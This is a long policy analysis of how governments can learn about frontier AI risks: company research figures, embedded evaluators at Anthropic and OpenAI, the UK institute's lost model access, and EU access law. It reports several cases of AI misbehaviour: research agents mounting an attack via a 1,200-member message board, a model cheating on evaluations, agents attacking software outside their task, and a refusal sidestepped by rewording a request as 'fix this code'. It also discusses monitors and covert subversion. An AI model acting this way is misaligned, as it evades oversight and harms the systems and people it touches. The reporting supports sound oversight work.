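The July incident came two months after METR's report and closely fits its conclusions. OpenAI's agents made little attempt to hide from human reviewers, yet eleven days passed between the start of the main message board and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. METR's reassurance holds only if a company monitors its agents.

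### How much research do the models do?

Governments also want to know how much AI is speeding up AI research, since this affects how soon the next advance will come. The available figures come from the companies. Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research work, and OpenAI has claimed to have an automated research intern. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

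These figures are all hard to interpret. If Anthropic's engineers write as much code as before and Claude writes four times that amount, Claude's share is 80%, although it has replaced no human work. The extra code might bring the next model forward by months, or it might be mostly tests and tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. OpenAI's hundredfold increase is in a share, which must have started at 1% or less because it can't exceed 100%.

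The word "leads" is even harder to interpret. It could mean that Claude chose the research question, or only that it did most of the steps after a person chose it. To check the figure, an outsider would need the list of tasks that Anthropic counted, the rules for classifying them and a sample of the work to reclassify. The outsider would also want to know whether projects were finishing faster, because that is what matters for a forecast and a count of tasks can't establish it. A government could ask for all of this without seeing a model's weights.

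The companies may well be right. They have the data, and a company that exaggerated would risk embarrassment if its next model disappointed. But they also have investors to impress, and officials who plan around these numbers are trusting a measure each company designed for itself.

### Forecasting the next model

Outsiders can judge a company's computing power much better than the efficiency of its methods. Researchers combine the two in "effective compute", the amount of computation a company would have needed to get the same performance with older methods. If a company triples its computing power and its methods become four times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold, but an outsider who can see only the chips would expect a threefold increase.

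In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic for this number. Anthropic provided an estimate of the increase for Claude Opus 4, but the published risk report discloses only that the estimate exists. METR agreed that publishing it could help competitors, and said that this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment. The public therefore lacks one of the most useful figures for a forecast.

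OpenAI's research model shows why training methods matter as well as size. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a forecast based on computing power would have treated the two as about the same. But OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork, and it accounted for about 95% of the activity in the attack. Although some of that difference may reflect how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, which METR doesn't report, nobody could have predicted a message board with 1,200 members from the number of chips.

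There is a reasonable case that governments can manage without inside information. Companies tend to announce their successes. OpenAI's unreleased model, for example, was in the news for its mathematics in May, well before the public could use it. Spending on data centres is visible years ahead. UK AISI can track AI hacking skills by testing the models it gets, and METR could fall back on the long-term trend when GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its results unreliable.

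People inside a company can also be badly wrong about their own models. In early July, the OpenAI leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message boards, although some of their colleagues had seen similar activity in May. An official with access to the same records might not have done any better.

A government can predict from the public record that models will be considerably better at hacking in a year, which may be all it needs to know to start replacing old software. The record has been a less reliable guide to how fast models will improve, since AISI has repeatedly underestimated the pace. AISI might have realized this sooner if it had seen results from checkpoints still in training, which the companies could see before anyone outside had a model to test.

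Companies could publish more without giving away their methods. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A long series would let outsiders see whether progress in basic prediction is speeding up. But they would learn little from it about improvements from post-training, which can make a model far more capable at a task without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

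## Evaluators who work inside the companies

Since October 2026, six researchers from the non-profit METR have had much the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk staff. OpenAI agreed to narrower arrangements with four outside organisations the following month. These evaluators can see training records and how the companies use their models internally, so they might fill many of the gaps in government testing without anyone building a model. But they all work for private organisations, and governments mainly learn what the companies' terms let them publish.

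### Two pledges and an accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies in an essay to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He promised that Anthropic would start by giving outside evaluators the same access as its employees, whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models' alignment during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too.

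Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord sets out four layers of control: the company's safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor and a committee of the board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause that commits each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

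That is a much weaker commitment than either chief executive had made. A company could satisfy it with an auditor who visited for a week and read documents the company chose. The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord doesn't specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The auditor's reports go to the company's board committee, and the clause doesn't provide for sending the government a copy.

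### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These conversations matter because outsiders often don't know which documents to ask for.

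Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture (the design of a model's network) remain off limits to METR, according to a Reuters report on NDTV. But CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes these subjects as grounds for redaction, and includes only "certain" details of architecture, so METR may be able to see some material that it can't publish.

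The first two exclusions probably matter little, since METR can judge most safety practices without reading customers' conversations or lawyers' letters. Excluding architecture is a bigger problem, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Company monitors that read the model's reasoning would then catch less, and METR could measure how much less but might not be able to explain why. The exclusion also means that a government couldn't learn how to build a model from METR's reports, even if METR published everything else it saw.

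Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and safety practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
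| Middle | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Highest (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

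### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI decides what each organisation needs for its task and provides it. This may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions ("subversion"). It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that hard tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. A government team could run its own hard tests, but the evidence on training and internal use is in the company's records.

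Even with the records, Apollo will find it hard to establish that something never happened. Suppose OpenAI's staff had run a million agent sessions and Apollo read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding an attempt at subversion. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 attempts in the million sessions. Apollo can improve on this by searching for suspicious sessions, and OpenAI has agreed to show it behaviour that the company's monitors flagged, though that material won't include anything the monitors missed.

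METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for what the company's tests and monitors missed. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records, and it can decide what to look for. But METR sees only that run, so a research model like the one behind most of the July attack would be within its scope only if it came out of that run.

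METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of the company's monitors but were still discussing its scope in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests OpenAI runs after training are adequate. It also plans a 2027 study of how the company uses those tests' results to decide whether to release a model. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

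Apollo's terms are the best documented of the four. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the terms of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. A Reuters report published by CNA describes the pilot.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people | One person from each |
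| Duration | Permanent, according to the September pledge | Four months | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Material | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions | Internal code and documentation |
| Limits | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual-property or technical reasons | Escorts on site; devices stayed on the premises |
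| Staff | Anthropic encourages them to share information | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Some technical staff |
| Publication | No approval needed | Independent conclusions in two reports | A broad summary; OpenAI received the full 61 pages |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions; Apollo can explain the effect | Sensitive information; evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |

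OpenAI has promised Apollo that it won't hide data or remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This promise is useful but may be hard to enforce, because information that makes a company look bad can also be a trade secret, and OpenAI decides which reason to give for removing it.

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions, according to Apollo's announcement as quoted by thezvi.

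Such a rule has a fair basis, since an employee may be wrong or know only some of the facts, but it also makes the company the judge of its own employees' testimony. Apollo could look for independent proof in the training records, but only if the run fell within the agreed scope and OpenAI hadn't withheld the data.

### What earlier visitors could see

Outsiders had worked with companies' private evidence before, under tighter restrictions. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. METR announced in March 2026 that one of its staff members had since spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents.

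In this exercise and the summer pilot at OpenAI, outsiders with internal access found weaknesses in company monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

OpenAI's terms for evaluators have improved in one important way. After the summer pilot, the evaluators had no independent right to tell readers that OpenAI had removed something. Apollo can disclose a removal and explain why it matters, which at least lets readers treat the conclusion with more caution when evidence is missing.

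### Control over publication

In practice, the companies did not readily accept evaluators' editorial independence. As recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

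Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

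The companies' main worry is that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion in October included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both companies, so any ban on working at two companies at once presumably applies to individual researchers. Such a ban would still have a drawback, because an evaluator who has seen inside two companies can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the other considers essential.

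More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked in an open letter for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR made its own proposals, including private interviews with staff, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. OpenAI's terms for Apollo don't provide for such interviews. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. This would probably make an employee hesitate to report a manager's mistake.

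### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees had another reason to be careful after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, he wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the message to remaining staff was that working closely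 with outside safety groups could get them fired.

OpenAI says the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement. OpenAI denies firing them for raising safety concerns and says it has never fired anyone for that. It has published no evidence about the alleged breach, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

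The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to retreat from outside evaluation, and particularly from METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). That hasn't happened, and METR was one of the four organisations OpenAI signed with in November. The dismissals may have a more lasting effect on staff. Even employees who believe OpenAI's account know that sharing the wrong thing with an evaluator can end a career, and they may not know exactly what they are allowed to share.

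### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent and bars them, for example, from holding its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A non-profit with other donors can meet this condition more easily than a commercial firm, which needs somebody to pay for its time. But evaluators may depend on a company for more than money. OpenAI will supply the computing power for Apollo's experiments, as it supplied the model credits for the Hugging Face investigation.

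Evaluators also need the company to invite them back. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. Still, the admission is good evidence that dependence on access can affect a report even when the evaluators are competent and honest.

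Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so informing the public isn't its main purpose.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to companies choosing their own outside evaluators, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would reduce evaluators' financial dependence on companies and prevent a company from replacing a critic with a more agreeable firm. It wouldn't get evaluators into a company that refused to admit them.

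### Can six people cover a company?

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he thinks the comparison counts against the company, because banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the arrangement in the same article and hopes it becomes standard.

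Apollo's team of six is large compared with earlier outside work. The Hugging Face investigation took three people six days at OpenAI's offices, or 18 person-days, while Apollo's team would have roughly 500 if all six worked full-time for four months. Evaluators who stay on site can also request missing data the morning after they notice a gap, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to wait for their third visit.

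Krell is right, though, that six people can't read everything. To have a good chance of seeing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts, a team would need to read about 30,000 of them, which would take 150 days at 200 a day. Evaluators will therefore have to rely on AI models to search the records, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they can't give a general assurance that nothing is wrong.

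### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme and thinks the company chose credible partners, but he argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI presented it as supporting the company's commitments under the White House accord, and he notes that the announcement didn't mention the pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker of its two promises, though he hopes the pilot will lead to more.

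Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

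The critics are right about the pledge, since an employee doesn't need approval to talk to most colleagues and doesn't lose access after four months. But restricted access may be enough for a well-defined question. If METR wants to know whether OpenAI's largest training run rewarded cheating, it needs that run's records far more than access to Slack. Employee-level access matters most for problems that nobody thought to include in the agreement, such as the message boards of May 2026. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of the boards, and an outsider who could read staff conversations might have asked what those signs meant.

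### What a government gets

A METR report on the speed of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the best sign of what embedded evaluators could tell a government. The work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, but METR had similar evidence: test scores for unreleased models, the company's estimates of its progress and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but that development could speed up further.

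For a government trying to forecast the next model, this is much better than Anthropic's own figure for the share of its research that Claude "leads", and it comes from someone who owns no shares in the company.

The public version is heavily redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that explaining what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold the explanation from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a government that can handle classified material. Without the explanation, officials can't tell whether the cause is specific to Anthropic or whether OpenAI and Google will soon speed up too.

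Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named a public body among its embedded evaluators. Government testers have had some access to companies' systems beyond finished models. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent that year, which helped it understand how the product was built, and later found two new security flaws in it. UK AISI has had access to versions of models without safeguards. This access is valuable, but it covers particular products, and neither institute is known to have staff who can search a company's training records or follow the internal use of its models from week to week.

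A government could ask for a confidential copy of each evaluator's full report. The reported terms do not provide for this, but it would expose far less than publication and save officials from repeating the work. Government staff would still lack the practical knowledge that comes from months of reading rollouts and talking to the people who run the training. The government could gain some of that knowledge by having staff join an embedded team or by hiring evaluators afterwards.

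The independence of public evaluators would also be in question. In November 2026 the Associated Press found that staff at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A company might hesitate to open its records to evaluators whose findings could serve a political purpose, and the public might doubt their reassurances.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes to put embedded evaluators into law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that his plan also includes compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed private bodies. A bipartisan bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would also embed outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for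 AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, but it can't make Anthropic stop a training run. A government might be able to, if it heard about the problem in time and understood the evidence.

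## Who can grant, limit or withdraw access

In the autumn of 2026, Britain lost early access to some of the newest American models because of decisions made in the United States. UK AISI had no legal right to demand access, and only new legislation could give it one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The US government has disrupted the work of its own testing body, CAISI, more than any company has. The European Union has a legal right to examine models, but that right probably wouldn't have helped with the first model Britain missed.

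### How Britain lost access and got it back

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only and did not give AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But OpenAI had just let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so not all of these companies had begun withholding access.

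The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the House of Commons on 9 September. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, answered that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed the incidents at OpenAI. The institute was presumably METR, in which case an American non-profit was about to get far more access to Anthropic than the British government had.

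AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he told Byrne that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Mint quotes his reassurance that AISI could still test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". Byrne had already complained, in a letter of 7 September, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

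That reassurance is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because different companies' models tend to gain them within months of each other. It is much weaker for safeguards and behaviour, because a test of Astra, for example, can't show whether Anthropic's filters work.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

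This makes some sense, because a model that finds flaws in government software is dangerous to that government until they are fixed. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, and a delay leaves British defenders less prepared if the model gets out or a rival company releases something similar. The official's claim about a standing policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished with Astra first.

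The September models were already on sale when the story broke, so AISI could presumably use them as an ordinary customer. It stood to lose the chance to test models before release, and probably access to the versions without safeguards that companies give to government testers.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that Britain had kept its access and that AISI was testing the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. When a journalist asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan replied that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test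 the latest generation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's speech were 41 days apart.

### What was confirmed

Much of this account comes from unnamed officials. OpenAI declined to comment on the White House's request, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately respond to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried. According to The Indian Express, ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats The Telegraph's account of the reversal.

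| Claim | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's letter to Byrne |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Politico's unnamed sources; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of that request | The Telegraph, as relayed by LBC; no public confirmation from Anthropic |
| The White House changed its mind | The Telegraph; Narayan said only that Britain had worked with the US government |
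| AISI is testing new models again | Narayan, who named Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

Narayan's example is weaker evidence than it looks because Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. AISI's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating again. Neither shows whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

It is also unclear who made the first decision. According to the Greek news report *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* from Reporter.gr, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was initially available only to organisations based in the United States, and that it was working with the American government to widen access. Officials may have requested the limit, or Anthropic may have expected them to object and restricted access without being asked. Britain would need to know which it was, because it might change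 Anthropic's mind by offering such things as useful test results or a good reputation with British customers, but changing a White House policy would require diplomacy.

### Companies and their home government

Companies had refused AISI access before any White House request. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, even though the companies had agreed to such testing at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

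The government has since been unwilling to give such details. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government does not give a running commentary. In March, when asked about xAI's Grok, Narayan cited "commercial and security sensitivities". These may be good reasons, but withholding the details allows a company to stop cooperating without the public finding out, and the Mythos 5.1 refusal became public only because somebody told a newspaper.

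Washington had also cut off foreign users in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both for everyone a few days after their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the record of a debate on 16 June, quotes a member of the House of Lords as saying the company had been given less than 90 minutes to make them unavailable to non-Americans. AISI had tested both models before launch, so Britain kept its results, but the minister in the debate said only that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

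A paper by outside researchers had triggered the controls. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the paper at Anthropic's request, disputed that it justified them. She wrote that Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security flaws, and that the researchers had then asked it to "fix this code" and turned the output into scripts that test the repairs. In her view, a company can't remove that ability without making its model worse at fixing bugs. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that 42 people in the industry signed a letter against the controls, partly because other models could do similar things. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered American officials expanded early access, according to ITPro.

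The June dispute ended with the American government getting earlier access to Anthropic's models, and by September the British government had less access. A foreign tester can lose access because of a dispute it has no part in, even if it does good work and keeps all its promises to the company.

### The same weakness in Washington

CAISI has an advantage over AISI in that the companies it tests are under its own government's jurisdiction. But *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the 2024 agreements with the two companies were memoranda of understanding and not legally binding. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can change its work or close it without asking Congress.

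Politics can quickly change who runs a testing body. CAISI lost its director, Collin Burns, after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, he had moved across the country and given up his shares in Anthropic to take the job, but his ties to the company reportedly still worried the White House, which was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons.

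Officials have good reason to keep a company's friends from judging its models, and giving up shares doesn't remove every conflict of interest. But almost everyone who has helped make a frontier model has worked for one of a few companies, so a government that rejects people with those ties will have few experienced candidates. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

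Control over access has also moved between offices within the government. Thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. In June the president's order gave the NSA the power to decide which models count as covered. By September the White House's cyber office was telling companies what to withhold from Britain. An agreement with CAISI would not have protected AISI from that request, because a different office made it.

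A law that made CAISI permanent would make it harder to abolish, but would not necessarily keep its director in the job. Companies could still refuse to hand over a model unless Congress also required them to cooperate.

### Do testers soften bad news?

AISI depends on companies' goodwill, which gives it a motive to avoid embarrassing them, but its publications show little sign of such restraint. Philenews' *Μοντέλα θέλησαν να εξαπατήσουν προγραμματιστές με τεχνικές χάκερ* describes AISI's August report on the runaway agents in its own tests, a 35-page document that named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In September AISI published its finding that Astra attacked software outside its task. Despite the bad publicity, OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra afterwards.

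Anthropic's case is less clear, because Mythos 5.1 came out within weeks of the August report and most of the misbehaviour it described was Anthropic's. Retaliation is possible but unlikely, because Anthropic said that nobody outside the United States had the model, and it would hardly have needed to exclude every other foreign organisation to punish AISI.

AISI's directors have also been frank about the industry in general. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But criticism of a whole industry is less likely to offend a supplier than a finding about its latest product.

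METR and Redwood Research admitted that wanting to be invited back had affected how they wrote about the Hugging Face attack, and a government body could feel the same pressure. According to *The UK has already built the watchdog*, an opinion column in Mint, AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and raise their concerns about new systems in private. This is normal for people who handle company secrets, but it means that outsiders would probably not hear if managers had toned down a report.

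The published reports can't settle the question, because outsiders don't know which findings were left out. If AISI had tested 30 models, found serious faults in ten and published five of those findings, the public would see five critical reports and might conclude that the institute was fearless. To check this, Parliament would need a confidential list of every test, with the main findings and the reason for each decision not to publish.

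Separating results about ability from results about safety would also help. A finding that a model is unusually good at hacking may alarm the public, but it also advertises the model's power. Whether a tester publishes findings of failed safeguards and disobedience is a better test of its independence, since a company gains nothing from publicity about them.

In the best-documented case of suppression, the White House told CAISI to pause publication in June 2026. No company is known to have asked for the pause.

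### What the law can reach

A legal right to access would make a tester less dependent on a company's goodwill, though how much less depends on what the law covers. The best-known right of this kind is in Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can use this right to check whether a company has complied with the Act, if the company's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks at European level. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work.

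The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Article 92 clearly covers the model. It does not mention weights, though its wording may be broad enough to include them. A company could argue that a secure interface is enough, and for many tests it would be. Source code is of limited use without the weights, because it describes only how to run the model.

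Companies must keep documentation on how they trained a model and where the data came from. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. This power goes well beyond the published terms of the British and American agreements, but it is uncertain whether it would cover millions of individual rollouts.

The Act mainly applies to models that a company puts on the European market, and it excludes research and testing before that point. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if it is used only internally, so long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission would probably have had no authority over OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, until the model attacked somebody. It probably had no authority over Mythos 5.1 either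 while only American organisations could use it.

The Commission does not have to make its requests for access public, so outsiders may not know whether it has used this power. It also needs people who can use the access it gets. Farrell (2026) reports in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the post of lead scientific adviser at the Commission's AI Office was still empty in April 2026, although applications had opened in late 2024. The office's technology specialists work on contracts renewed yearly for at most six years.

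The US state of Illinois has chosen audits. An audit can cover a company's procedures and records as well as its models, but officials see only the auditor's report unless the law also entitles them to the underlying evidence.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further. Besides embedding outside evaluators, it would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer. Because this power covers development, it could apply to a model that a company uses only internally. But officials would first have to know about the risk, so the power would be of little use unless they could see training records or companies had to report incidents.

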